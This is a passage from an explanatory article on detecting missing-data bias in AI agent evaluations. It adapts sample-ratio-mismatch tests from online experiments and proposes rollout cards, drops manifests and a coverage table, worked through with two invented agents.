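Microsoft runs a chi-square check on its A/B tests to detect a "sample ratio mismatch", an unexpected ratio of users between the groups. Fabijan and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*, compare a mismatch to a fever because many different faults can cause it and it doesn't identify which one did.

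If agents A and B lost reports at the same rate, each would be expected to leave half of their combined 1,780 reports, or 890. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences from that number, each divided by the number expected:

χ² = (800 − 890)² / 890 + (980 − 890)² / 890 ≈ 18.2

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 50,000 comparisons (p ≈ 0.00002), so the difference in reporting is almost certainly real.

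This version of the test uses only the number of reports. An evaluator who has logged the launches can run a more sensitive test by comparing A's 200 missing reports out of 1,000 with B's 20 out of 1,000, which gives a chi-square of about 165. The added sensitivity matters when the difference is smaller. With B at 980 reports and Microsoft's threshold of p < 0.0005, the first test would flag A only once its reports fell to about 830, while the second would flag it at about 950.

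Both calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the 1,000 runs are 10 attempts at each of 100 tasks, a few faulty tasks can cause most of the losses, and the tests will overstate the evidence of a general difference between the agents.

Evaluators who watch a live dashboard also need a test that allows repeated checks. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) points out that the chi-square test's guarantees hold only if it is performed once. Repeating it after every batch produces too many false alarms, so the paper provides a sequential test that can be repeated as data arrive.

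Microsoft looks for the cause of a mismatch by dividing the data into segments, such as users of each browser, and checking where the mismatch is concentrated. Gupchup and colleagues describe an experiment on the note-taking app OneNote in which new users saw either three introductory screens or one. The data for all users showed no mismatch, but among new users the one-screen group was about 4% larger. The three-screen version had failed to send data when people abandoned the introduction, which removed some of its least engaged users from the data and made the one-screen version look worse. After the team fixed the bug, the two versions performed equally well. For agents, useful segments include the task, the harness version, the time of day and the reason the run ended.

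Missing data can conceal an effect even when both groups in an experiment lose data equally. In a Skype video experiment, both groups lost more than 10% of their video data, and the time video spent frozen appeared unchanged. Gupchup and colleagues simulated the missing calls under two assumptions about how the new version had affected them. Freezing fell by 2.47% under one assumption and rose by 2.43% under the other, so the team treated the experiment as inconclusive.

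### What to publish beside a score

Skype's experiment reports show the rate of data loss next to the results. If more than 5% of a type of record is missing, the team marks every measure that depends on that type as invalid. Agent A would fail this rule, and agent B would pass. The 5% limit comes from simulations of Skype's own measures and may be too high for agents. If unreported runs succeed 50 points less often than reported ones, a 5% loss makes the measured success rate 2.5 points too high.

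Masters and colleagues audited 50 repositories and found no failure counts beside headline scores. They propose publishing a "rollout card" with each set of results. The card preserves the record of each run, including the task, the agent's actions, the files it produced, the timing and any failures. It also states the rules used to turn those records into a score. The record shows a failure as a change of status, so a failure can't go unlogged as an unhandled error might.

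Each score on the card has a "drops manifest", which lists the data used in the calculation, the filters applied and the kinds of information left out. For agent A's 70%, the manifest would show that a filter kept only reported runs and excluded 200 others. If the card included the checked outcomes of those 200 runs, a reader could calculate the 60% from the same data. When Masters and colleagues regraded saved outputs from several benchmarks, changing only the reporting rule moved scores by up to 20.9 percentage points.

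A drops manifest can't list a run that never reached the record, so the card still needs a separate launch list. Some of its descriptions of lost information also depend on what the researchers declare. For private user sessions, researchers can withhold data from the card, but they must record on it what is missing and why.

Evaluators who can't publish full records can still publish a short table. The one below, for the invented agents, assumes that A states 70% and B states 65% in every report, and that step limits and provider outages caused all the missing reports. An evaluator who has not checked the unreported runs should leave the successes for those runs blank and give the range instead of the success rate over all launches.

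| Invented example | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs planned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs launched | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs repeated or excluded | 0 | 0 |
| Usable final reports (coverage) | 800 (80%) | 980 (98%) |
| Unreported: step limit | 150, of which 15 succeeded | 12, of which 1 succeeded |
| Unreported: provider outage | 50, of which 25 succeeded | 8, of which 4 succeeded |
| Unreported: cause unknown | 0 | 0 |
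| Outcomes checked without the report | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Success rate, reported runs | 70% | 65% |
| Success rate, all launches | 60.0% | 64.2% |
| Range if the unreported runs were unchecked | 56–76% | 63.7–65.7% |
| Overconfidence, reported runs | 0 points | 0 points |
| Possible overconfidence, all launches | −4 to +16 points | −0.5 to +1.5 points |
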